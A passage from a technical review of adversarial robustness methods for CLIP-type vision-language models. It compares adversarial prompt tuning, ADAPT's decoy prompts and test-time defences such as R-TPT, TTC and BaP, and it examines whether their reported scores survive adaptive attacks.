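Chen and colleagues tracked the test loss during APT's training on Caltech101. It stayed flat on adversarial images of base classes but rose on adversarial images of new classes, faster than the loss on clean images of those new classes. They call this robust generalisation overfitting. It differs from the robust overfitting already known from image classifiers, where the loss rises on adversarial test images of the classes used in training.

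Their explanation is that the prompt learns pseudo-robust features, cues that withstand attacks on the base classes but don't help the model recognise other classes. Average accuracies suggest that much of the drop in robust accuracy has a simpler cause, which is that APT makes the model worse at recognising new classes even without an attack. At ε = 4/255, APT lowers clean accuracy on new classes from 42.16% to 30.13% and robust accuracy from 16.14% to 10.96%. Robust accuracy is therefore 38% of clean accuracy before training and 36% after.

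Training length could also explain the overfitting. Chen and colleagues found the gap between base and new classes in every setting they tried, but their shortest run was 50 passes over the data. CoOp recovered most of its lost accuracy on new classes when Khattak and colleagues cut its training to 10 passes. FAP, which holds up much better than APT on new classes, also trains for 10. Training an APT prompt for 10 passes would show how much of the overfitting remains.

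### ADAPT's decoy prompts

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, ADAPT, which trains extra prompts to pick up the misleading features so that the main prompt can avoid them. They illustrate the idea with a classifier that has two inputs, a semantic feature and a shortcut. In the base data, the two classes are centred at (1.5, 3.0) and (−1.5, −3.0), so the shortcut separates them by twice as much as the semantic feature does. In the new data, the shortcut is reversed and the centres are (1.5, −3.0) and (−1.5, 3.0).

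Suppose a classifier gives the semantic feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 2, in proportion to how far they separate the base classes. The centre of the positive class scores 1.5 + 2 × 3.0 = 7.5. An attacker who can change each feature by up to e can lower the score by 3e, so the prediction flips only when e exceeds 2.5. A classifier that uses only the semantic feature scores 1.5 and fails once e exceeds 1.5. Adversarial training on base classes therefore favours using the shortcut. On the new data, the first classifier scores 1.5 − 6.0 = −4.5 and is wrong even without an attack, while the second still scores 1.5.

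In the toy example, a decoy classifier learns the shortcut, and training keeps the main classifier orthogonal to the decoy. This works because the shortcut separates the classes more widely than the semantic feature does. If the semantic feature separated them more widely, the decoy would probably learn that feature instead, and training would push the main classifier away from it.

For CLIP, each training step has three parts:

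1. Attack the images using the main prompt, which ADAPT calls the target prompt.
2. Pick one of two decoy prompts at random. Train it to classify the altered images while keeping its class vectors away from those of the hand-written prompt.
3. Train the target prompt on the same images with the loss L_CE + β‖w − w⁰‖₁ + λ cos²(w̄, w̄_decoy).

The second term of that loss keeps the class vectors w near those of the hand-written prompt, w⁰, much as KgCoOp does. The third pushes the target prompt's average class vector towards a right angle with the decoy's. After training, the user deletes the decoys, so classification is as fast as with APT. Training on ImageNet took 9.65 hours instead of 5.83 and used more than twice the memory.

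The table gives averages over 11 datasets at ε = 4/255, all measured with a TeCoA encoder. ADAPT-M is the version of ADAPT with prompts in both encoders.

| Method | Base, clean | Base, robust | New, clean | New, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 44.51 | 14.62 | 42.16 | 16.14 |
| APT | 58.62 | 27.40 | 30.13 | 10.96 |
| ADAPT without the right-angle term | 60.19 | 27.56 | 37.52 | 13.16 |
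| ADAPT | 60.04 | 27.48 | 38.98 | 15.65 |
| FAP | 58.00 | 27.96 | 39.77 | 16.17 |
| ADAPT-M | 56.82 | 28.52 | 41.39 | 17.76 |

ADAPT recovers most of the accuracy that APT loses on new classes, without losing any on base classes. It still falls short of the hand-written prompts on new classes, but ADAPT-M exceeds them there by 1.6 points in robust accuracy. EuroSAT again has a large influence, accounting for 41% of ADAPT's gain in robust accuracy over APT.

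The third row separates the effect of the decoys from that of the penalty, because the decoys affect the target prompt only through the right-angle term. Without that term, ADAPT is APT with a penalty for moving away from the hand-written prompt. The penalty accounts for 7.4 of the 8.9 points gained in clean accuracy on new classes and 2.2 of the 4.7 points gained in robust accuracy. The decoys add the other 2.5 points of robust accuracy, so they seem to help specifically against attacks.

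#### Why the decoys help is less clear

The right-angle term applies to averages over all classes, but a classifier depends on the differences between classes. In the toy example, if one class vector contained +2 of the shortcut and the other −2, their average would contain none, so the classifier would satisfy the term despite relying heavily on the shortcut.

Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new classes. It assumes that CLIP's vectors split into a semantic part and a shortcut part, that the hand-written class vectors lie entirely in the semantic part, and that they separate the new classes by a margin γ. The target prompt then makes no more errors than the assumption allows if

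γ > 2ε_sem + 2Bε_U

where ε_sem is the largest distance between a learned class vector and its hand-written original, ε_U is the largest shortcut component of a learned class vector, and B limits the shortcut component of the image. But under the same assumptions, a learned vector can only gain a shortcut component by moving away from its original, so ε_U is never larger than ε_sem. Staying close to the hand-written prompt is therefore enough for the guarantee, with or without decoys.

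An experiment on the texture dataset gives the two-part picture some support. Chen and colleagues learned a projection that extracts the part of each image vector most useful for base classes under attack. On new classes, that part reached 10.65% robust accuracy and the remainder reached 14.98%. But the complete vector reached 18.48% with hand-written prompts in the main tests. If the extracted part were a misleading shortcut, removing it should have raised accuracy on new classes.

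#### Stronger attacks and other datasets

AutoAttack lowers all the scores on new classes but barely changes their order. Over ten datasets, robust accuracy was 8.56% for APT, 12.19% for FAP, 12.59% for ADAPT and 13.79% for ADAPT-M. Hand-written prompts scored 13.18%, so the best learned prompt's advantage shrinks to 0.6 points.

Chen and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against ADAPT. It uses the decoys to find the three wrong classes most likely to confuse the model, runs a targeted attack towards each, and keeps the most harmful result. Robust accuracy fell from 27.48% to 23.62% on base classes and from 15.65% to 13.66% on new ones.

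The choice of method hardly matters when prompts are trained on ImageNet and tested on ten other datasets. Hand-written prompts averaged 33.03% clean accuracy and 10.85% robust accuracy. The four learned prompts had robust accuracy 0.9 to 1.3 points higher and clean accuracy 0.6 to 2.0 points lower.

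## Defences applied at test time, and whether their scores can be trusted

A prompt trained on adversarial images stays fixed after training, so it can't be adjusted to the attack on a particular image. Test-time defences work on each incoming image, and their published scores are much higher. On ImageNet images attacked with a perturbation budget of 1/255, the 2026 method closed-loop bidirectional prompting scores 58.42%, while AdvMaPLe, which trains MaPLe's linked prompts on adversarial images, scores 22.40%. But many scores for test-time defences were measured against attackers who did not know the defence existed.

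### R-TPT: tuning the prompt and voting over views

R-TPT modifies test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which offers almost no protection against attacks. Like TPT, it creates random views of each image, selects the most confident ones and adjusts the context vectors to them. It differs in two ways:

- It makes the prediction for each selected view more confident, whereas TPT does this for their average.
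- It then classifies all the views, including the original image, with the new prompt and takes a weighted average of the predictions.

TPT's loss, the entropy of the average prediction, has two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/B) Σ_b H(p_b) + (1/B) Σ_b D_KL(p_b ‖ p̄)

Here p_b is the prediction for view b, p̄ is the average prediction and B is the number of selected views. The first part measures how uncertain each view is. The second measures how much the views disagree, and R-TPT drops it. In the earlier example of two views that confidently predict different classes, disagreement accounts for 0.49 of the total entropy of 0.69. If one of the two is the attacked original and the other a crop, TPT would mostly push them to agree, which could pull the crop towards the wrong answer.

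R-TPT's final average weights each view by how similar its image vector is to those of its nearest neighbours among the views. The original attacked image tends to lie far from its own crops, and in *R-TPT*'s example its weight is close to zero. A weight that small requires a softmax with a low temperature. At a temperature of 1, a view with an average similarity of 0.6 would get only about a quarter less weight than one with 0.9.

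In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured what each part contributes, using a large CLIP-type encoder, eight datasets and a budget of 4/255. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Version | Unaltered images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over views | 74.37 | 55.09 |
| Weighted average | 75.40 | 61.55 |
| Weighted average with TPT's tuning | 75.80 | 61.09 |
| Weighted average with R-TPT's tuning | 75.74 | 61.92 |

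Tuning the prompt adds only 0.37 points of robust accuracy, so nearly all the protection comes from the vote. This makes sense because an attack depends on many tiny pixel changes adding up, and cropping and resizing the image disrupts them.

R-TPT is slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, measured 176 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.4 for plain CLIP on the same graphics card. A user could skip the tuning and keep the weighted vote, which would avoid the backward pass through the text encoder and lose almost no accuracy.

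Later methods try to choose or use the views better. *SS-TPT* scores the quality of each view and uses the scores both to tune the prompt and to make the prediction, so it needs fewer views. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) introduces A-TPT, which uses attention to find informative parts of the image. The paper reports 45.7% robust accuracy with ViT-B/16 and a 5-point lead over R-TPT with ViT-B/32.

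### TAPT and TAME: matching reference statistics

TAPT (Test-Time Adversarial Prompt Tuning) also tunes a prompt for each image, but adds information about normal activity inside the image encoder. *TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TAPT and extends it.

The developers first train one prompt on unaltered ImageNet images and another on adversarial ones. With each prompt, they record the mean and variance of the vectors at every layer of the image encoder. When a test image arrives, the method creates 255 views, adds the original and keeps the most confident 10%. It then takes a single tuning step to lower

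H(p̄) + α·D_adv + (1 − α)·D_clean

D_adv and D_clean measure how far the current means and variances are from the two sets of references. The method then classifies the image and resets the prompt.

TAME replaces TAPT's single prompt with five and trains a small network to mix them for each image. It also adds two penalties, one for relying too heavily on a single prompt and one for prompts that become too similar. With ViT-B/16, average robust accuracy over 11 datasets under PGD was 48.1% for TAPT, 51.6% for TAME and 48.9% for R-TPT.

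### TTC: attacking the attacked image

Test-time counterattack (TTC) changes the image instead of the prompt. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found that a little random noise moves the image vector of an attacked picture less than that of an unaltered one. They call this "false stability" and use it to decide when to intervene:

1. Add random noise n of up to 4/255 to image I and measure the relative shift in its vector, s = ‖f(I + n) − f(I)‖ / ‖f(I)‖, where f is the image encoder.
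2. If s is at least 0.2, treat the image as unaltered and classify the noisy version.
3. If s is below 0.2, take two PGD steps that push the image vector as far as possible from its starting point, within a budget of 4/255.
4. Average the initial noise and the perturbations after each step, with weights of about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. Add the result to the image and classify it.

The counterattack needs no training or labels because it only moves away from the current vector. It can also make larger changes than the attacker, since its changes don't have to go unnoticed.

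Across 16 datasets, TTC raised accuracy on images attacked at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. Random noise of the same size reached 3.9% on the attacked images. A plain vote over nine flipped and cropped views reached 33.3%, although that result varied by about 4 points between runs. At 4/255, TTC with five steps reached 20.6% on attacked images, but accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images dropped from 59.7% to 34.0%.

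Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured TTC at about 34 milliseconds per image, ten times as long as CLIP takes but a fifth as long as R-TPT.

### Better ways to spot an attacked image

TTC's stability test often misclassifies unaltered images as attacked. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increased average robust accuracy to 44.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 47.8%.

Malik and colleagues found that false stability holds only for weak noise. As the noise grows, the ordering reverses, and the vectors of attacked images move much further than those of unaltered ones. They saw the same reversal with Gaussian noise and with strong changes of colour or geometry. They attribute this to the attack placing the image vector in a small, fragile region, which it leaves only under strong noise.

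They use this reversal for drift gating. The gate adds noise of up to 24/255 and applies a defence only if the image vector moves by more than 0.85. Replacing TTC's own test with this gate raised accuracy on unaltered images from 61.7% to 73.2% and left robust accuracy almost the same (69.7% and 69.6%). The gate applied no defence to about 90% of unaltered images, and it requires one extra pass through the image encoder. Using gated TTC before R-TPT also raised R-TPT's robust accuracy from 61.9% to 72.2%.

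The signal largely disappears in encoders trained on adversarial images, such as FARE, so drift gating can't help there. TTC also adds less to some of these encoders. It raised TeCoA's average robust accuracy by only 2.5 points, but FARE's by 13.9.

BaP, the method introduced in *Backdoor as Probe*, builds a detector into CLIP. Its developers compare the activity of 1,000 ImageNet images before and after an attack at one layer of the image encoder. From the average difference they construct a direction t, using only directions in which unaltered images show little activity. They then change that layer's weight matrix W to

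W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

so that activity along t produces an extra output along a chosen direction y. This works like a backdoor whose trigger is the trace of an attack. If the output along y exceeds a threshold, BaP takes two steps to move the image vector away from its current position and one to bring it back towards the activity typical of unaltered images.

On 16 datasets attacked with perturbations of 1/255, BaP raised robust accuracy from 1.0% to 52.3%, about one point above R-TPT's score. It took 3.8 milliseconds for an unaltered image and 57.4 milliseconds for an attacked one.

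### Closed-loop bidirectional prompting

Unlike TTC and R-TPT, closed-loop bidirectional prompting requires adversarial training beforehand. Liu and colleagues trained it on ImageNet for five passes, with CLIP's encoders frozen. The trained parts are context vectors and two small networks, which correct the text and image vectors for each incoming image:

1. Compute class vectors from "a photo of a [CLASS]". These fixed vectors are the anchor.
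2. Create 32 random views of the image.
3. Turn the class vectors into image prompts with the first network, and encode each view with those prompts.
4. Turn the resulting image vector into a shift of the context vectors with the second network, much as CoCoOp's Meta-Net does. Compute new class vectors for that view.
5. Turn the new class vectors into new image prompts and encode the view again.
6. Compare the final image and class vectors, then take a similarity-weighted vote over the views, much as R-TPT does.

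The loop in step 5 changes very little. On the texture dataset, accuracy under attack rose from 38.5% to 54.5% after one round, although the image vector was already within about two millionths of its final position after the first encoding. The gain must therefore come from the new class vectors. In a separate ablation, removing the loop lowered robust accuracy by only 0.9 points.

Liu and colleagues also prove that an image change δ moves the final vector by at most L‖δ‖/(1 − q), where L is the image encoder's sensitivity to pixels and q measures how strongly one round of the loop depends on the previous one. Since q is about 0.0001, the limit is practically L‖δ‖, the same as for a single encoding. The theorem shows only that the loop doesn't amplify an attack, not that it weakens one.

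Using several views matters much more. On textures at 4/255, robust accuracy was 10.3% with one view, 19.4% with two and 47.2% with four, with no clear gain beyond that. For the 47 texture classes, the method took 92 milliseconds per image with eight views and 227 milliseconds with 32. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 32 views would require 32,000 prompt encodings per image.

#### What the ImageNet comparison measures

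In Liu and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet at 1/255, closed-loop prompting scored 58.42%, SCC 49.77%, TTC 38.41% and AdvMaPLe 22.40%. SCC (Self-Calibrated Consistency) is an earlier test-time defence that requires predictions to be consistent in meaning and across views. Over ten datasets, closed-loop prompting's lead over SCC shrinks to 3 points (52.77% against 49.71%).

The scores were not all measured against attackers with the same knowledge. TTC's 38.41% is identical to the result Xing and colleagues published for an attacker who knew CLIP but not TTC. AdvMaPLe was tested against an attacker who knew its prompts. Closed-loop prompting was supposedly tested against one who knew every part of it, but a defence that uses randomness can make such knowledge hard to use.

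### How a defence can hide gradients

PGD relies on information about how each pixel affects the loss. A defence can block that information in several ways, making the attack fail even though the model is no more robust.

**Random views.** The attacker computes a gradient for one set of crops, but the defence then draws another. Suppose the gradient for a pixel averages 1 across crops, with a standard deviation of 3. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and with one draw the sign is right 63% of the time. Averaging the gradient over several draws, known as expectation over transformation (EOT), raises this to 75% with four draws and 91% with 16.

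A small pixel change usually leaves the selected views unchanged, but sometimes it swaps one view for another, and the gradient doesn't reflect that swap.

A detector's yes-or-no decision has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but the attacker can work on the score behind it, for example by adding a penalty when the score looks suspicious. This is especially effective if the defence leaves unsuspicious images alone. In drift gating, any image that moves by 0.85 or less goes to plain CLIP, whose accuracy under attack was 0.01%. In TTC, an image with a shift of 0.2 or more gets only random noise.

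The defences R-TPT and TTC take gradient steps before they classify an image, so an attacker has to compute gradients through those steps or approximate them.

A sound test uses an attacker who knows the whole defence and computes gradients through all of it, replacing any step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. If the defence is random, the attacker averages gradients over enough random draws that adding more no longer lowers accuracy. The test should also include the full AutoAttack, which contains a random search that works without gradients. It should try larger perturbation budgets too, and accuracy should approach zero as the budget grows. Even then, the measured accuracy is only an upper limit on the defence's true robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist.

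### What remains under stronger attacks

The table lists stronger tests of several of the defences. In the first and third rows, the attacker averages gradients over four random draws.

| Defence | Test | Budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | averaged gradients, by Liu and colleagues | 1/255 | 12.8% on textures, 45.8% on Caltech101 |
| TTC | AutoAttack, in *Backdoor as Probe* | 4/255 | 0.0% to 0.6% on four groups of datasets |
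| Closed-loop prompting, trained on ImageNet | averaged gradients, by its developers | 1/255 | 28.7% on textures, 73.1% on Caltech101 |
| BaP | penalty for triggering the detector, by its developers | 1/255 | 27.2% on ImageNet |

#### R-TPT and closed-loop prompting

R-TPT's main tests use adversarial images generated against the original CLIP. In one such test, with ViT-B/16 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, R-TPT kept 32.8% accuracy on textures. The averaged attack reduced accuracy to less than half of that with a budget of 1/255. The two tests may have used different encoders, but the drop is so large that R-TPT seems to depend heavily on the attacker not knowing about it.

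Liu and colleagues tested their own method, closed-loop prompting, more thoroughly than most, but the results conflict. After training on 16 images per class, it scored 57.57% on textures under 100-step PGD at 1/255 in the main comparison. In the averaging test, it scored 22.93% with one draw per step and 19.28% with four. On Caltech101, its score fell from 92.01% to 60.37%.

Averaging can't be the main cause, because most of the drop on textures already appeared with a single draw. The attack in the main comparison probably handled the random views differently, but Liu and colleagues don't discuss the gap. The lower scores are the safer estimate, and they reverse the ranking. FAP and AdvMaPLe, which use fixed prompts and the same number of training images, scored 31% to 32% on textures and 67% to 69% on Caltech101. However, the version trained only on ImageNet stays ahead of AdvMaPLe on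 both datasets.

Restarting PGD from different random points also lowered accuracy much more than a single run did. With eight restarts, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 54.9% on pets and from 57.6% to 37.8% on textures.

Liu and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's attacks, both of which use gradients, so this test is a weak check for hidden gradients. Closed-loop prompting scored 68.9% on pets and 31.9% on textures at 4/255. At 1/255, it scored 38.95% on textures, the same as under ten-step PGD. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between the correct class and its closest rival, closed-loop prompting averaged 60.4% on eight datasets, compared with 53.4% for SCC.

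#### A warning sign in TAPT and TAME

TAPT, TAME and R-TPT all scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. With ViT-B/16, TAPT's average rose from 48.1% to 53.8%, TAME's from 51.6% to 54.1%, and R-TPT's from 48.9% to 51.4%. In the same experiments, undefended CLIP's average fell from 4.5% under PGD to 0.1% under AutoAttack, and that of an adversarially trained prompt fell from 22.7% to 17.2%.

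A stronger attack on the complete defence shouldn't leave more images correctly classified. Most likely, the attack optimised the images against CLIP without the test-time tuning. An image that fools CLIP more reliably won't necessarily do so after it is cropped and the prompt is changed. Wang and colleagues also tested TAME against a Carlini–Wagner attack, where it averaged 55.0%, and a transfer attack, where it averaged 50.9%. These scores show that TAME resists several standard attacks, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who prepares for it.

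#### TTC and the methods that revise it

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for a test-time defence had already broken such defences for conventional classifiers. They formulate an attack of this kind on TTC but report no results for it. The attack approximates TTC's counterattack by one gradient step and computes gradients through that step. They did test TTC against an ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, under which it had 38.2% accuracy.

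TTC's robustness also varies widely between papers. Under PGD at 4/255, it averaged 20.6% in Xing and colleagues' tests, between 1.2% and 14.7% on the four groups of datasets in *Backdoor as Probe*, and 69.7% in Malik and colleagues' tests. The three papers used different encoders and datasets. Malik and colleagues' encoder was larger and was trained on different data, so TTC may depend strongly on which model it protects.

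Malik and colleagues made their adversarial images on undefended CLIP, arguing that a real attacker wouldn't know about the defence. Their results for an EOT attack imply that gated TTC kept about 67.6%, only 2 points less than under PGD. But the defence still needs testing against an attacker who keeps the image vector's movement below 0.85 so that the gate stays closed.

In *Backdoor as Probe* (BaP), Wang and colleagues tested their detector against an attack designed to evade it. The attack maximises the classification loss minus a penalty, weighted by β, that applies whenever the detector's score exceeds the threshold. BaP's accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6% with β = 0, 34.0% with β = 0.01, 27.2% with β = 0.1 and 34.7% with β = 1, so raising β from 0.1 to 1 made the attack less effective. An attacker could try all four weights on each image and keep whichever works, which would reduce accuracy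 to at most 27.2% and probably less. The attack took only ten steps and didn't compute gradients through BaP's repair of suspicious images, so it isn't a complete test of the defence.
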